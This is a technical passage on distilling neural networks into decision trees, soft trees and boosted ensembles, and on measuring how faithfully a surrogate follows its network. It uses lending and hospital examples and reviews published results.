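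In a shorter paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), the same researchers, Bastani, Kim and Bastani, trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within two years. They deliberately included the time until it returned as an input, which no doctor could know in advance. This input appeared in all ten distilled trees and was the first test in six of them, so a reviewer would have noticed it at once.

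In another experiment, forests predicted students' grades, with gender as one of the inputs. Gender appeared in seven of the ten distilled trees. In the forests behind those seven, changing a student's recorded gender moved the predicted grade by an average of 0.49 points out of 20. The forests behind the other three also used gender, but its effect was only 0.25 points, too weak for gender to be chosen for one of the tree's few splits. So if an applicant's sex or age is missing from a distilled tree, a lender cannot conclude that its network ignores it. To find out, the lender has to change that input and run the network again.

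### Fitting a tree to a network's raw scores

TREPAN uses yes/no labels. In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018), the tree instead learns from the network's logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities in its final step. For a yes/no outcome, these scores are on the same logarithmic scale as a scorecard. The researchers fit a CART tree to the logits by minimising squared error, as with the five applicants. If there are several possible outcomes, each leaf stores an average logit for each one. A final step converts these averages into probabilities.

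They prefer logits because very small probabilities all look like zero. On the logit scale, the difference between a 0.1% risk and a 1% risk is about as large as the difference between 10% and 50%. This is useful if the network's estimates for unlikely outcomes are informative. It can be unhelpful for a lender that refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%, because the tree may use a test to separate two groups that the lender would approve anyway. Such a lender might do better with ordinary probabilities, and it can easily try both.

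The researchers report gains of about 1 to 5 percentage points over normally trained trees of the same depth. They tested the method on handwritten digits and on the board game Connect-4, where the task was to predict a game's result from the position of the pieces.

| Dataset | Network | Distilled tree, depth 10 | Better normal tree, depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.25% | 86.55% | 84.50% |
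| Connect-4 | 86.62% | 73.42% | 70.44% |

They trained two normal trees at each depth, one with Gini impurity and one with entropy, a similar measure. The gains near 5 points come from comparisons with the worse of the two. The distilled trees beat the better one by 0.8 to 3.2 points at depths from 6 to 10. At depth 10, distillation closed only about a sixth of the gap between the normal tree and the network.

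When the researchers removed the depth limit, the gain fell to 0.9 points on digits and 1.5 on Connect-4. So the network helped more when the tree had to be small, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a readable tree. But a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, and the tests on digits compare the brightness of single pixels, so even the smaller trees may be hard to read. The results show that training on raw scores can produce a better tree than training on plain labels, but a lender would have to test how much this helps on loan applications.

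### Training the network so that a small tree can follow it

The methods so far try to copy a finished network. If the network has learned a complicated boundary between good and bad risks, a small tree can't match it, no matter how well the analyst chooses the cases. Tree regularisation, which Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Beyond Sparsity*, instead changes how the network is trained. It adds a penalty when a tree would need long paths to imitate the network, which steers training towards networks that a small tree can copy.

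Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, give the fullest account. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × average path length

The algorithm finds the average path length by fitting a tree to the network's current yes/no predictions and averaging the number of tests each case goes through. In the lender's three-test tree, everyone goes through two tests, so the average is 2. Without the job test, the 700 borrowers with smaller debts would go through one test and the other 300 would go through two, so the average would be 1.3. A larger λ gives a simpler tree, usually with some loss of accuracy.

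Wu and colleagues chose average path length over the total number of tests in the tree because it reflects the work of checking a typical prediction by hand. A tree can score well on this measure even if a few unusual patients have very long paths. The measure is reasonable for a doctor who wants to understand the model in general, but less helpful for those patients.

The path length has no useful slope, which makes the penalty hard to train with. A network learns by making many small changes to its weights, using the slope of the total to find the direction that reduces it. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the fitted tree exactly as it was, but occasionally it adds or removes a test, so the path length stays constant and then jumps.

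Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, much smaller network to estimate the average path length from the main network's weights. Its estimate changes smoothly, so training can follow its slope. The algorithm records the main network's weights at many points during training, fits a tree each time to find the true path length, and trains the estimator on these pairs. It retrains the estimator regularly on recent examples because the main network keeps changing. Wu and colleagues also added examples from networks with random weights, since the main network didn't provide enough examples. They say this works for networks with hundreds of units, which are large enough for many medical tasks but far smaller than the largest modern networks.

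In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The network predicted five outcomes, including death in hospital and the need for a ventilator, from 35 vital signs and laboratory results. They compared tree regularisation with standard penalties on large weights. When the trees had average paths of 20 to 30 tests, tree regularisation improved the network's AUC by 0.05 to 0.15. Paths that long are hardly readable, but the trees they showed to a sepsis specialist were much smaller, with seven tests for the need for a ventilator and 13 for death in hospital.

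The specialist found the ventilator tree sensible, because several of its tests measured how well the patient was breathing. The other tree surprised him because it predicted death for some young patients with no organ failure and survival for others with organ failure. This led to ideas about what information might be missing from the records. But the network itself may not make these predictions, because this tree matched the network's predictions on only 81% of test cases, the lowest figure among the five outcomes, compared with 90% for the ventilator tree. Before a hospital changes its network because of a strange branch, it should run patients from that branch through the network to check whether the predictions are the same.

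The disagreement may arise partly because the network retains information from earlier hours. The tests in the published trees compare single measurements with thresholds, and none of them measures whether a patient is getting better or worse. An analyst could add inputs such as the change in blood pressure over the past six hours.

The researchers also used the records of 53,236 people with HIV to predict 15 outcomes of treatment. With average paths of 10 to 15 tests, tree regularisation improved AUC by 0.03 to 0.15 for predicting a dangerously low count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. For other outcomes the gain was 0.03 to 0.09, with paths of 20 to 30 tests. The trees' predictions matched the network's in 84% to 93% of cases. The tree that predicted which patients would struggle to keep taking their medicine relied on the amount of virus in the blood and the number of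 previous treatments, which fits earlier medical studies.

All of these AUC figures are for the networks, not the distilled trees. Wu and colleagues consider some disagreement between the network and the tree desirable, because they hope the network will do better on difficult cases. Tree regularisation therefore suits a hospital that will keep using the network and wants a tree to explain it. If the hospital wants to replace the network with the tree, it needs to measure the tree's own accuracy. In either case, the hospital must control how the network is trained, so it can't apply the method to a finished product from a vendor.

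If one small tree can't match the network's predictions for every patient, Wu and colleagues suggest regional trees, with a separate complexity penalty for each group of patients that doctors already treat differently. The network can then use different rules in each group, as long as each set is simple.

### Recent developments

Much of the recent work concerns sequences of decisions, where each decision affects the next. A treatment recommended today affects the patient's condition tomorrow, so a few small mistakes by the tree can lead to conditions that never arose when the network made the decisions. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this with DAgger, an older imitation-learning algorithm. The tree makes decisions for a while, the network labels the resulting situations with the decisions it would make, and the algorithm adds them to the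 training data and grows a new tree. This would be hard to do with real patients, so a hospital would need a good simulator. A lender that makes one decision per application has much less need for DAgger.

Adding such cases has a drawback, Li and colleagues point out, because the tree is then shaped partly by situations the network may never encounter. Their method uses only situations the network did encounter, and weights each disagreement by how much worse the tree's choice is than the network's. They tested it on simple control tasks, a fighting game and a driving simulator. The same idea would suit lending, where approving someone who defaults may cost four times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. The tree could then follow the network most closely where a mistake would be expensive.

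Another approach is to fit a small tree around a single case, as LIME does with linear models, instead of fitting one tree to the whole network. State and colleagues note that analysts often train such local trees on invented cases near the one they want to explain. This is easier than copying the whole network, but in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the fidelity of ordinary local trees levelled off or fell once the network had more than two or three layers. The researchers attribute this to the trees' tests, which compare one input with a threshold and so can only approximate a smooth curve with a series of steps. Their alternative, a tree that includes parts of a neural network, kept a higher fidelity, but it is unclear how easily people can read it.

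Some researchers also expect more from a copy than similar outputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a simple rule to keep matching the network after the researchers disable every part the rule doesn't mention. This test would address Rudin's objection that two models can agree while using different inputs, but it needs access to the network's internals, which a bank rarely has for a vendor's product.

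*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* adds a step in which a language model turns the distilled tree into a plain-English explanation. An applicant would probably rather read two sentences than a diagram. But the language model can introduce errors in addition to the tree's disagreements with the network.

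## Distilling a network into soft trees or tree ensembles

A small ordinary tree often loses most of the network's accuracy advantage, as it did on handwritten digits. More flexible models can do better. A soft decision tree weighs all the inputs at every node, a neural-backed decision tree keeps the network and arranges only its last step as a tree, and an ensemble adds up hundreds of ordinary trees. But with these models, Ana would no longer have a path as plain as "debt payments over 40% of income, and a missed payment".

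### How a soft decision tree makes a prediction

In an ordinary tree, an applicant with debt payments at 40.1% of income goes one way and an applicant at 39.9% goes the other. Frosst and Hinton replace this sudden divide with a gate at each node, which calculates the probability of taking the right-hand branch:

p = σ(β(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

Each x is an input, each w is a weight, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the total into a probability. When β is 1, a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 1 gives 73%. A larger β makes the gate sharper, so when β is 5, a total of 1 gives 99%.

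A gate has the same form as a logistic regression, so it works like a small scorecard. Suppose the gate at the root multiplies Ana's debt ratio of 0.46 by 5, adds 1 for her missed payment, subtracts 0.3 for each of her three years in her job, and subtracts a constant of 1.4. The total is 2.3 + 1 − 0.9 − 1.4 = 1.0, so with β at 1 she goes right with probability 73% and left with probability 27%. At the next level, the right-hand gate gives her a 70% chance of going right again, and the left-hand gate gives her a 40% chance of going right.

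The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf stores a fixed probability for each possible outcome, which here means a single default rate.

| Leaf | Probability that Ana reaches it | Default risk at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 0.73 × 0.70 = 0.51 | 30% |
| Right, then left | 0.73 × 0.30 = 0.22 | 12% |
| Left, then right | 0.27 × 0.40 = 0.11 | 10% |
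| Left, then left | 0.27 × 0.60 = 0.16 | 4% |

To predict Ana's risk from this table, the tree can use the most likely leaf, which gives 30%, or average all four leaves, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 19.7%. If the lender's limit is 20%, it would refuse her under the first method and approve her under the second. Frosst and Hinton found the average slightly more accurate, but they used the most likely leaf because an explanation of the average would have to include every gate in the tree.

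Even the path to the most likely leaf can include a branch that the applicant was less likely to take. Suppose the root sends an applicant left with probability 55% and right with probability 45%. If the left-hand gate splits evenly, each leaf on that side has a probability of 27.5%. If the right-hand gate gives 90% to one of its leaves, that leaf has a probability of 40.5%, and the tree uses it for the prediction even though the root favored the left side. A letter that described this path as a series of tests the applicant had met would be wrong about the first test.

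### Training the gates and leaves

CART chooses one test at a time. For a soft tree, the analyst fixes the size in advance and then adjusts all the gates and leaves together by gradient descent, the method of small steps also used to train networks. Gradient descent works here because a small change in a weight changes the probabilities slightly, while moving a hard threshold either changes nothing or sends someone to a different leaf.

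For each case, training tries to reduce

loss = Σ P(leaf) × [−Σ T(outcome) × log Q(leaf, outcome)]

P is the probability of reaching the leaf, T is the target probability of each outcome, and Q is the probability stored at the leaf. The part in square brackets, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the leaf's probabilities equal the target's. If the network puts Ana's risk at 35%, the cross-entropy is 0.65 for the leaf at 30% and 1.15 for the leaf at 4%. Training can lower her loss by making her more likely to reach the 30% leaf, or by moving the leaves' probabilities towards 35%. Because the formula calculates a loss for each leaf separately, training favours leaves that predict well on their own, which suits a tree that will use only one of them.

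Frosst and Hinton's targets combined the network's predictions with the true labels. They also had to add a penalty, because some gates got stuck early in training, sending almost every case down the same branch. The sigmoid is nearly flat at that point, so small changes to the weights have almost no effect and the gate stops learning. For each gate the penalty is

−λ × (½ log a + ½ log(1 − a))

where a is the average probability of going right, with each case weighted by its chance of reaching the gate. With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.69 for an even split and 1.52 when 95% go the same way.

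An even split makes less sense lower in the tree, where a gate might handle only two kinds of case, one much more common than the other. Frosst and Hinton therefore halved the penalty at each successive level, which improved accuracy. The penalty is still strongest at the root. If 3% of a lender's applicants had recently been bankrupt, a first gate that separated them from everyone else might be useful, but the penalty would discourage it.

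### Accuracy gained and weights to read

Frosst and Hinton tested the method on handwritten digits, the outcomes of Connect-4 games, and capital letters described by simple numerical measurements.

| Dataset | Network | Soft tree trained on labels | Distilled soft tree | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% | 8 |
| Connect-4 | Not reported | 78.63% | 80.60% | 8 |
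| Letters | 95.9% (several networks combined) | 78.0% | 81.0% | 9 |

Distillation added two or three percentage points of accuracy each time. That closed about half of the gap to the network on digits, but only a sixth on letters. The letter data is more like a loan application than the digit data is, since each input is a named measurement, so a lender shouldn't count on closing half of the gap.

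The soft gates seem to contribute more to accuracy than the distillation does. Frosst and Hinton's soft trees at depth 8 beat the ordinary trees that Liu, Wang and Matwin distilled at depth 10 by about 10 percentage points on digits and 7 on Connect-4. However, the two teams ran separate experiments with different networks.

These gains come with much longer explanations. Each gate has a weight for every one of the 784 pixels in an image from the digits dataset, so a path of eight gates contains 6,272 weights and eight constants. The whole tree has 255 gates and nearly 200,000 weights. If the tree averaged its leaves, all of those weights would affect the prediction.

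The weights of a gate form an image the same size as a digit image, so a reader can see which areas push a case to the right. For example, one gate low in the tree only has to separate 3s from 8s, and its picture highlights the two areas where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. In the Connect-4 tree, the picture for the first gate shows that it separates games with pieces on the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre, and someone who knew nothing about the tree could learn something about the game from that.

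A loan application has no such picture. With 20 inputs, a path of eight gates would have 160 weights, and Ana's debts might push her right at the first gate and left at the second. Going right also doesn't mean "likely to default", since it only leads to another group of gates and leaves. A soft tree of depth 2 or 3 would be more manageable, but each path would still be two or three scorecards in a row, and a lender would need a good reason to prefer that to one scorecard.

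The lender can still find true reasons by changing Ana's facts and rerunning whichever model made the decision. This works with the original network as well as with a soft tree that has replaced it, so it is no reason to distil.

### Neural-backed decision trees

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps almost the whole network. The method is for networks that sort images into classes such as cat, dog, car and truck. The last layer of such a network scores each class with a separate set of weights, and the network picks the class with the highest score. *NBDT* replaces that final choice with a tree.

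"Neural-Backed Decision Trees" builds the tree from the weights of the network's last layer. It pairs classes with similar weights, then joins the pairs into larger groups until all the classes meet at the root. Each leaf is one class. At each node, the tree compares the scores of the groups below it, and a group's score is the average of its classes' scores.

Suppose an image scores 3 for cat, 2 for dog, 1 for truck and 0 for car. The animals average 2.5 and the vehicles 0.5, which convert to probabilities of 88% for animal and 12% for vehicle. Among the animals, the scores for cat and dog convert to 73% for cat and 27% for dog, so the overall probability of cat is 0.88 × 0.73, or about 64%. The output is "animal, 88%; cat, 73%", and a person can check each step. As in Frosst and Hinton's tree, the prediction is the leaf with the highest overall probability.

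The researchers also train the network to make these group decisions well by penalizing it for giving the correct leaf a low probability. The penalty makes a large difference when there are many classes. On a set of 100 classes, it raised the tree's accuracy from 61.9% to 77.1%. The table gives results for one network type, ResNet18, and for a classic decision tree that used the same internal features.

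| Dataset | Classes | Network | Neural-backed tree | Classic tree on the same features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.97% | 94.82% | 93.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.92% | 77.09% | 64.45% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64.13% | 64.23% | 52.09% |

The tree loses almost no accuracy, which is unsurprising because it keeps nearly all of the network. Although Wan and colleagues cite finance and medicine as their motivation, the method doesn't help a lender that only predicts default or repayment. With two classes, the tree has a single node, whose probability is the network's own output. A hospital could make more use of the method, for example to sort skin images into dozens of possible diagnoses.

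### What the nodes mean

The branches of a neural-backed tree are easy to follow, but its tests are hard to follow because they use features that the network has calculated from the image, and nothing in the tree shows what those features measure. *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020), by the same researchers, explains that a neural network makes the decision at every node.

The names of the nodes are therefore guesses. They come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. If the classes under a node are cat and dog, the node is named "mammal", the most specific term that covers both. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, WordNet supplies names for only some of the nodes. It also has no suitable term for groups that share a shape, such as pencils and wires, or a setting, such as fish and boats.

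Wan and colleagues check a node's name by collecting images of things that were not in the network's training data. If a node separates animals from vehicles, for example, it should send elephants to the animal side. They measure the share of images that go to the expected side, and try another name if it is low. For one accurate network, the animal and vehicle node sent about 80% to 95% of these images to the expected side. In tests on ResNet18, the share was 75% for animals against vehicles and 68% for carnivores against hoofed animals.

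The same kind of check showed that one node's name was misleading. When the researchers fed in photographs of seashores with no vehicles in them, 88% went to the vehicle side, mostly to "ship", because the node was responding to water. A node that a hospital had labelled "lung disease" might likewise respond partly to the type of scanner, and a doctor couldn't tell that from the label. A less accurate network produced a group of frogs, cats and aeroplanes that has no sensible name.

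*SegNBDT* (2020), a follow-up that labels regions within an image, calls this a major limitation of the original method, whose rules are "only hypothesized". It addresses this by looking for the objects or object parts, such as wheels, that a test responds to.

### Testing the explanations on people

Wan and colleagues ran several surveys to see whether the tree's explanations helped people. They compared these explanations with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network.

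In one survey, people saw explanations for three images and had to pick the one that the model had misclassified. They found 237 of 600 mistakes with the tree's explanations and 87 of 600 with saliency maps. Picking at random would find about 200, so the tree's explanations were only a little better than guessing. The saliency maps seem to have misled people, unless some participants declined to choose. Part of the task was impossible because the survey hid the tree's final step, where about 37% of its errors occurred.

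Another survey used images so blurred that people got only 27% right without help. The researchers then showed people two conflicting predictions, one from the tree with its series of decisions and one from the original network with a saliency map. Each was right for 30% of the images, and both were wrong for the rest. People's accuracy rose to 42.5%, but 52% of their answers agreed with the tree and only 28% with the network, although the two were equally accurate.

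The researchers describe this as an improvement in trust. For a hospital it could equally be a warning, because people agreed with the tree's explanations more than its accuracy justified. When the researchers asked people directly which explanation they trusted, 65.9% of those with a preference chose the tree. Among images both models got wrong, the share rose to 73.5%. A doctor who finds a series of named steps convincing still needs evidence of how often those steps are right.

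### Tree ensembles as students

Researchers were distilling networks into tree ensembles well before the current networks for tabular data appeared. In *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015) used records of 398 children in intensive care with acute lung injury. They trained networks to predict whether a child would die and how long the child would need a ventilator, then trained gradient-boosted trees to reproduce the networks' predictions. Some of the networks processed the measurements in order, day by day, which an ordinary tree cannot do.

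The published version of the work, *Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction*, reports that its approach outperformed the best existing methods on both tasks. With 398 patients, though, the standard error of an AUC near 0.8 is at least 0.02, so small differences between the models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

Che and colleagues also say that the method gives clinicians interpretable models, and *Demystifying the Black Box*, a review of models for neurological intensive care, credits it with "intrinsic interpretability of tree structure". A single tree with three tests is interpretable, but the student had 100 trees of depth 3, so one prediction could involve 300 tests, more than any doctor would work through at the bedside. Che and colleagues concede that an ensemble is harder to interpret than a single tree. Doctors can instead use summaries, such as a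 ranking of the inputs or a graph of how the predicted risk changes, on average, as one measurement rises.

### Distilling tabular foundation models for hospitals

The newest teachers are tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are usually distilled for speed. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) at the company Lexsi Labs point out that these models normally need a graphics processor, while many hospital computers have none and may have no internet connection. They distilled six such models into boosted trees and small networks on 19 health datasets.

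These teachers need an extra precaution because they use past cases and their outcomes for every prediction. If the patient being scored is already among those cases, the model can more or less copy the recorded outcome, and the soft label becomes almost 0% or 100%. Tanna and colleagues therefore split the records into five parts, as in cross-validation, so that every patient's score comes from a teacher that wasn't given that patient's outcome.

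The table compares one of the teachers, TabPFN-2.6, with its student, an ensemble made with LightGBM, another gradient-boosting program. AUC is an average over 16 datasets with yes/no outcomes. Calibration error, the gap between predicted risks and actual rates, is an average over 12 of them. If 30% of the patients whose predicted risk is about 20% have the outcome, the error for that group is 10 points, or 0.10. The last two columns cover eight datasets and show the differences between groups of patients, such as men and women, in the share the model flags and in its error rates.

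| Model | AUC | Calibration error | Gap in share flagged | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.857 | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.183 |
| LightGBM trained on the records | 0.853 | 0.090 | 0.145 | 0.167 |
| TabPFN-2.6 (teacher) | 0.870 | 0.053 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| LightGBM distilled from TabPFN-2.6 | 0.862 | 0.061 | 0.131 | 0.125 |

Across all six teachers, the LightGBM students kept 98.8% to 99.6% of their teacher's AUC. These percentages overstate how much distillation preserves, because random guessing scores 0.5, which is 57% of TabPFN-2.6's AUC. Logistic regression trained without a teacher reached 98.5% of it. A more useful baseline is LightGBM trained on the records. TabPFN-2.6's AUC was 0.017 higher than this baseline and its student's was 0.009 higher, so distillation kept about half of the teacher's advantage.

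The XGBoost students did better, scoring between 0.868 and 0.875, compared with 0.854 for XGBoost trained on the records. Some slightly outperformed their teachers. Part of this gain may have come from the settings. The students stopped adding trees once their results on held-out data stopped improving, while the ordinary models used a fixed configuration, which can easily overfit a dataset of 300 patients. Tanna and colleagues have not yet published a test that isolates the effect of the soft labels in the tree students. They did run such a test on the small networks, using five datasets, and the networks did better by 0.034 when trained on plain outcomes instead of soft labels.

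The figures also need some caution because the paper is inconsistent. An appendix gives an AUC of 0.906 for a student that scores 0.863 in the main results, apparently on the same 16 datasets. The text also reports that AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.749 after distillation on a kidney-disease dataset with three outcomes, but the averages for datasets with more than two outcomes show no such loss. Until the researchers resolve these discrepancies, hospitals should follow their recommendation to treat distillation for more than two outcomes as experimental.

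The distilled LightGBM models were clearly better calibrated than those trained on the records, and about as well calibrated as logistic regression. Calibration matters when a decision depends on a threshold, because a lender with a 20% limit will make the wrong decision on some applicants if a predicted risk of 20% is really 28%. The fairness results were mildly encouraging, as the LightGBM students had slightly smaller average gaps between groups than their teachers, by 0.013 for the share flagged and 0.014 for error rates. But one student's gap in error rates grew by 0.015, and Tanna and colleagues warn against assuming that the averages will hold for other patients.

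### A test on 153 datasets

*Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, repeated the exercise on 153 datasets, including several on credit. The best teacher, TabICLv2, had an average AUC of 0.908. XGBoost distilled from it scored 0.882, compared with 0.872 for XGBoost trained on the records and 0.876 for CatBoost.

The conference summary of *Pocket Foundation Models* reports that the student reached 97.1% of TabICLv2's AUC, while CatBoost reached 96.5% without a teacher. The student therefore closed about a fifth of the AUC gap between CatBoost and TabICLv2 (0.006 of 0.032). It beat CatBoost on only 51% of the datasets, but the difference is still statistically significant because its average lead on the datasets where it did better was 0.021, and its average deficit where it did worse was 0.010.

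That margin may disappear against a stronger baseline. The paper's abstract describes the CatBoost models as tuned, but according to its description of the experiments, they were not tuned for individual datasets. McElfresh and colleagues found that light tuning can matter as much as the choice between a network and boosted trees. Each result also comes from a single run.

On datasets with up to 21 inputs, the student beat CatBoost by 0.011 on average, but on wider ones it did so by only 0.001. The FICO credit data falls in the wider group, with 23 inputs, and many credit files have more. On a set of internet advertisements with 1,558 inputs, the teacher was already slightly worse than CatBoost, at 0.972 against 0.978, and the student fell to 0.950. Comparing the teacher with a boosted ensemble first would avoid distilling a teacher that is worse than the ensemble. Tanna and colleagues found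 that better teachers produced better boosted students, so this comparison is also a good way to choose between teachers.

Calibration again carried over well, with the tree students usually within about 0.01 of their teachers. The students were also much faster. TabICLv2 took 151 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while the XGBoost student took 1.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. But CatBoost took 1.2 milliseconds, so speed is a reason to distil only for someone who would otherwise run the foundation model. Tanna and colleagues did not test what happens when the population changes over time, as it normally does in lending.

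### Explaining a decision from 300 trees

The boosted students in both 2026 studies could have up to 300 trees of depth 6. A prediction can therefore involve 1,800 tests, and the trees can have a total of 19,200 leaves. Ana's debt ratio might appear in hundreds of those tests with dozens of thresholds, so no single path is the reason for her refusal.

If the ensemble replaces the network, the lender can still use feature attributions to get reasons for its decisions, and can train it with monotonic constraints. The ensemble's predictions will then differ from the network's wherever the network breaks a constraint, and the lender should welcome those differences.

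If the network still makes the decisions, a tree ensemble is a poor way to explain them, because nobody can read the ensemble and the lender could compute attributions for the network itself.

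## Measuring how closely the tree follows the network

To measure fidelity, an analyst runs the tree and the network on the same cases and compares their outputs. Papers usually report the result as a single percentage. That figure is easy to misread when most cases have the same outcome, as in lending, where most applicants are approved. It also depends heavily on which cases the analyst chooses.

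### Agreement on decisions

If both models give a decision, fidelity is the share of cases on which they agree:

fidelity = cases with the same decision ÷ all cases tested

*Concept Tree* (2019) uses this measure for surrogate trees. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* also uses it, on 20,000 cases that were not in the tree's training data.

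Suppose Ana's lender makes its decisions with a network and explains them with the three-test loan tree. The lender runs both on 1,000 new applicants.

| | Tree refuses | Tree approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network refuses | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Network approves | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The tree and the network agree on 920 of the 1,000 applicants (140 refusals and 780 approvals), so fidelity is 92%. A tree with no tests, which approved everyone, would score 80%. The network refused 200 people, but for 60 of them the tree's path ends in "approve", so the lender has no valid explanation for 30% of the people it refused.

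Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The network refuses 20% of applicants and the tree refuses 16%. If the tree refused applicants at random, both models would refuse 0.20 × 0.16 = 3.2% of applicants and both would approve 0.80 × 0.84 = 67.2%, so they would agree on 70.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.920 − 0.704) ÷ (1 − 0.704), or about 0.73. For yes/no outcomes, Bastani and colleagues instead use the F1 score, treating the black box's outputs as the correct answers. The loan tree's F1 score for refusals is 0.78. The tree that approves everybody scores 0 on both measures.

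Kappa and F1 still don't show which applicants the errors affect. A different tree might refuse all 200 people the network refused, plus 80 others. Its fidelity would also be 92%, but every applicant the network refused would have a path that ends in a refusal, and the 80 mistakes would affect people who don't need a notice. The lender should therefore ask for agreement on refusals and approvals separately. For the loan tree, these are 70% and 97.5%.

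It should also ask for agreement at each leaf.

| Leaf | Tree's decision | Applicants | Network refuses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large debts, missed payment | Refuse | 90 | 86 | 96% |
| Large debts, none missed | Approve | 180 | 45 | 75% |
| Smaller debts, under six months in job | Refuse | 70 | 54 | 77% |
| Smaller debts, longer in job | Approve | 660 | 15 | 98% |

Ana's leaf is one of the leaves where the tree follows the network closely. Of the 60 unexplained refusals, 45 are in the second leaf, so the network must be using some other fact to refuse people with large debts and no missed payments.

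Groups of applicants need the same check. If 50 of the 1,000 applicants were self-employed, the tree could agree with the network on only 30 of them and still reach 92% overall. Estimates from small groups are less certain. The 70% figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 200 refusals, and about 10 with 20 refusals. The lender can quickly collect more cases from this month's applicants, because measuring fidelity doesn't require waiting to see who defaults.

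High agreement is only a minimum requirement for an explanation, since two trees can match the network equally well and still give different reasons.

### Agreement on probabilities

If the lender also uses the estimated risk itself, for example to set an interest rate, it needs to know how far apart the two estimates are. A common measure is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(network − tree)² ÷ Σ(network − network's average)²

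The score equals 1 if the tree matches every estimate and 0 if the tree does no better than giving everyone the network's average. It is negative if the tree does worse than that. For the five applicants whose risks ranged from 5% to 48%, the tree with one test and two leaves scores 0.99.

The tree and the network can lead to different decisions even when R² is high. If the network puts an applicant's risk at 21% and the tree puts it at 19%, a lender with a 20% limit would refuse her using the network and approve her using the tree. Very different estimates can also lead to the same decision, as 25% and 60% would both result in a refusal. A lender that changes its limit should recalculate how often the two models' decisions agree, even if neither model has changed.

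R² treats a gap of nine points the same way wherever it occurs. For a hospital, a tree that gives a 1% risk of death when the network gives 10% may be much worse than one that gives 41% when the network gives 50%. Kullback–Leibler divergence reflects this. With p as the network's probability and q as the tree's,

divergence = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is 0.144 for the first pair and 0.016 for the second, so the first mismatch counts nearly nine times as much.

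A simpler measure, the L1 distance, adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) uses it for trees that imitate game strategies computed by a solver. In the final version, each node uses only five of 156 inputs. This tree matches the solver less closely than versions that weigh all the inputs, because it drops many small corrections. The researchers accepted this loss so that the five inputs a reader sees at a node are all the inputs the tree uses there. A lender makes the same trade-off when it limits the size of a tree.

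### The cases used for the measurement

A bank that rents a model from a vendor may not have the data used to train it. The bank can still send the model invented applications and train a tree on the outputs, but a tree with high fidelity on those applications may follow the model much less closely on real ones.

In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) describe a network that predicted credit card default from 23 facts about clients in Taiwan. They grew a tree on 10,000 randomly generated clients. The tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of these clients, but on only 25.3% of real ones.

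One of the tree's rules was that anyone who had paid more than 373,000 in one earlier month would not default, whatever their history of late payments. Enough of the invented cases met this condition for the rule to seem useful, but only 6 of the 30,000 real clients did. Of the rest, 29,928 ended at a single leaf marked "default". A reviewer who had only the tree and the 82.7% figure might have concluded that the network ignored late payments by people who had once made a large payment.

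The 25.3% agreement in the example came from an unlucky draw of invented clients. Over ten repetitions with new invented clients, the same procedure averaged 69% agreement on the real data, with a standard deviation of 18 points. Even 69% is poor, because a tree that never predicted default would have agreed with the network about 75% of the time. The tree in the example predicted default for nearly everybody and agreed with the network on 25.3% of clients, so the network must have predicted default for about a quarter of them.

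Marton and colleagues propose a method that needs no cases when the analyst applies it. They train a second network on many examples of small networks, and it learns to turn a network's weights directly into a tree. On eight datasets, mostly from banking and medicine, its trees had an average fidelity of 86.2%, compared with 73.2% for the best way of inventing cases. On the credit card data, though, its tree scored 75.8%, barely more than the tree that never predicts default, so the score alone is little evidence that the tree describes the network well. The tree's first test, whether the previous month's payment was at least three months late, is still more sensible than the 373,000 rule.

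Most banks have a simpler solution. Even if the vendor won't share its training data, they can grow the tree on some of the applications they have received and measure fidelity on others.

They also have to repeat the measurement as their applicants change. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict house prices in California using only the middle 80% of areas by income, then tested it on richer and poorer areas. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 in the middle range but fell to 0.29 in the poorest tenth. In the richest tenth it was again about 0.65, but the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 9% smaller than the network's, whereas in the middle range it had been 38% larger. Fidelity did not reveal this reversal, because the network was less accurate in the richest areas but the surrogate still matched it about as closely.

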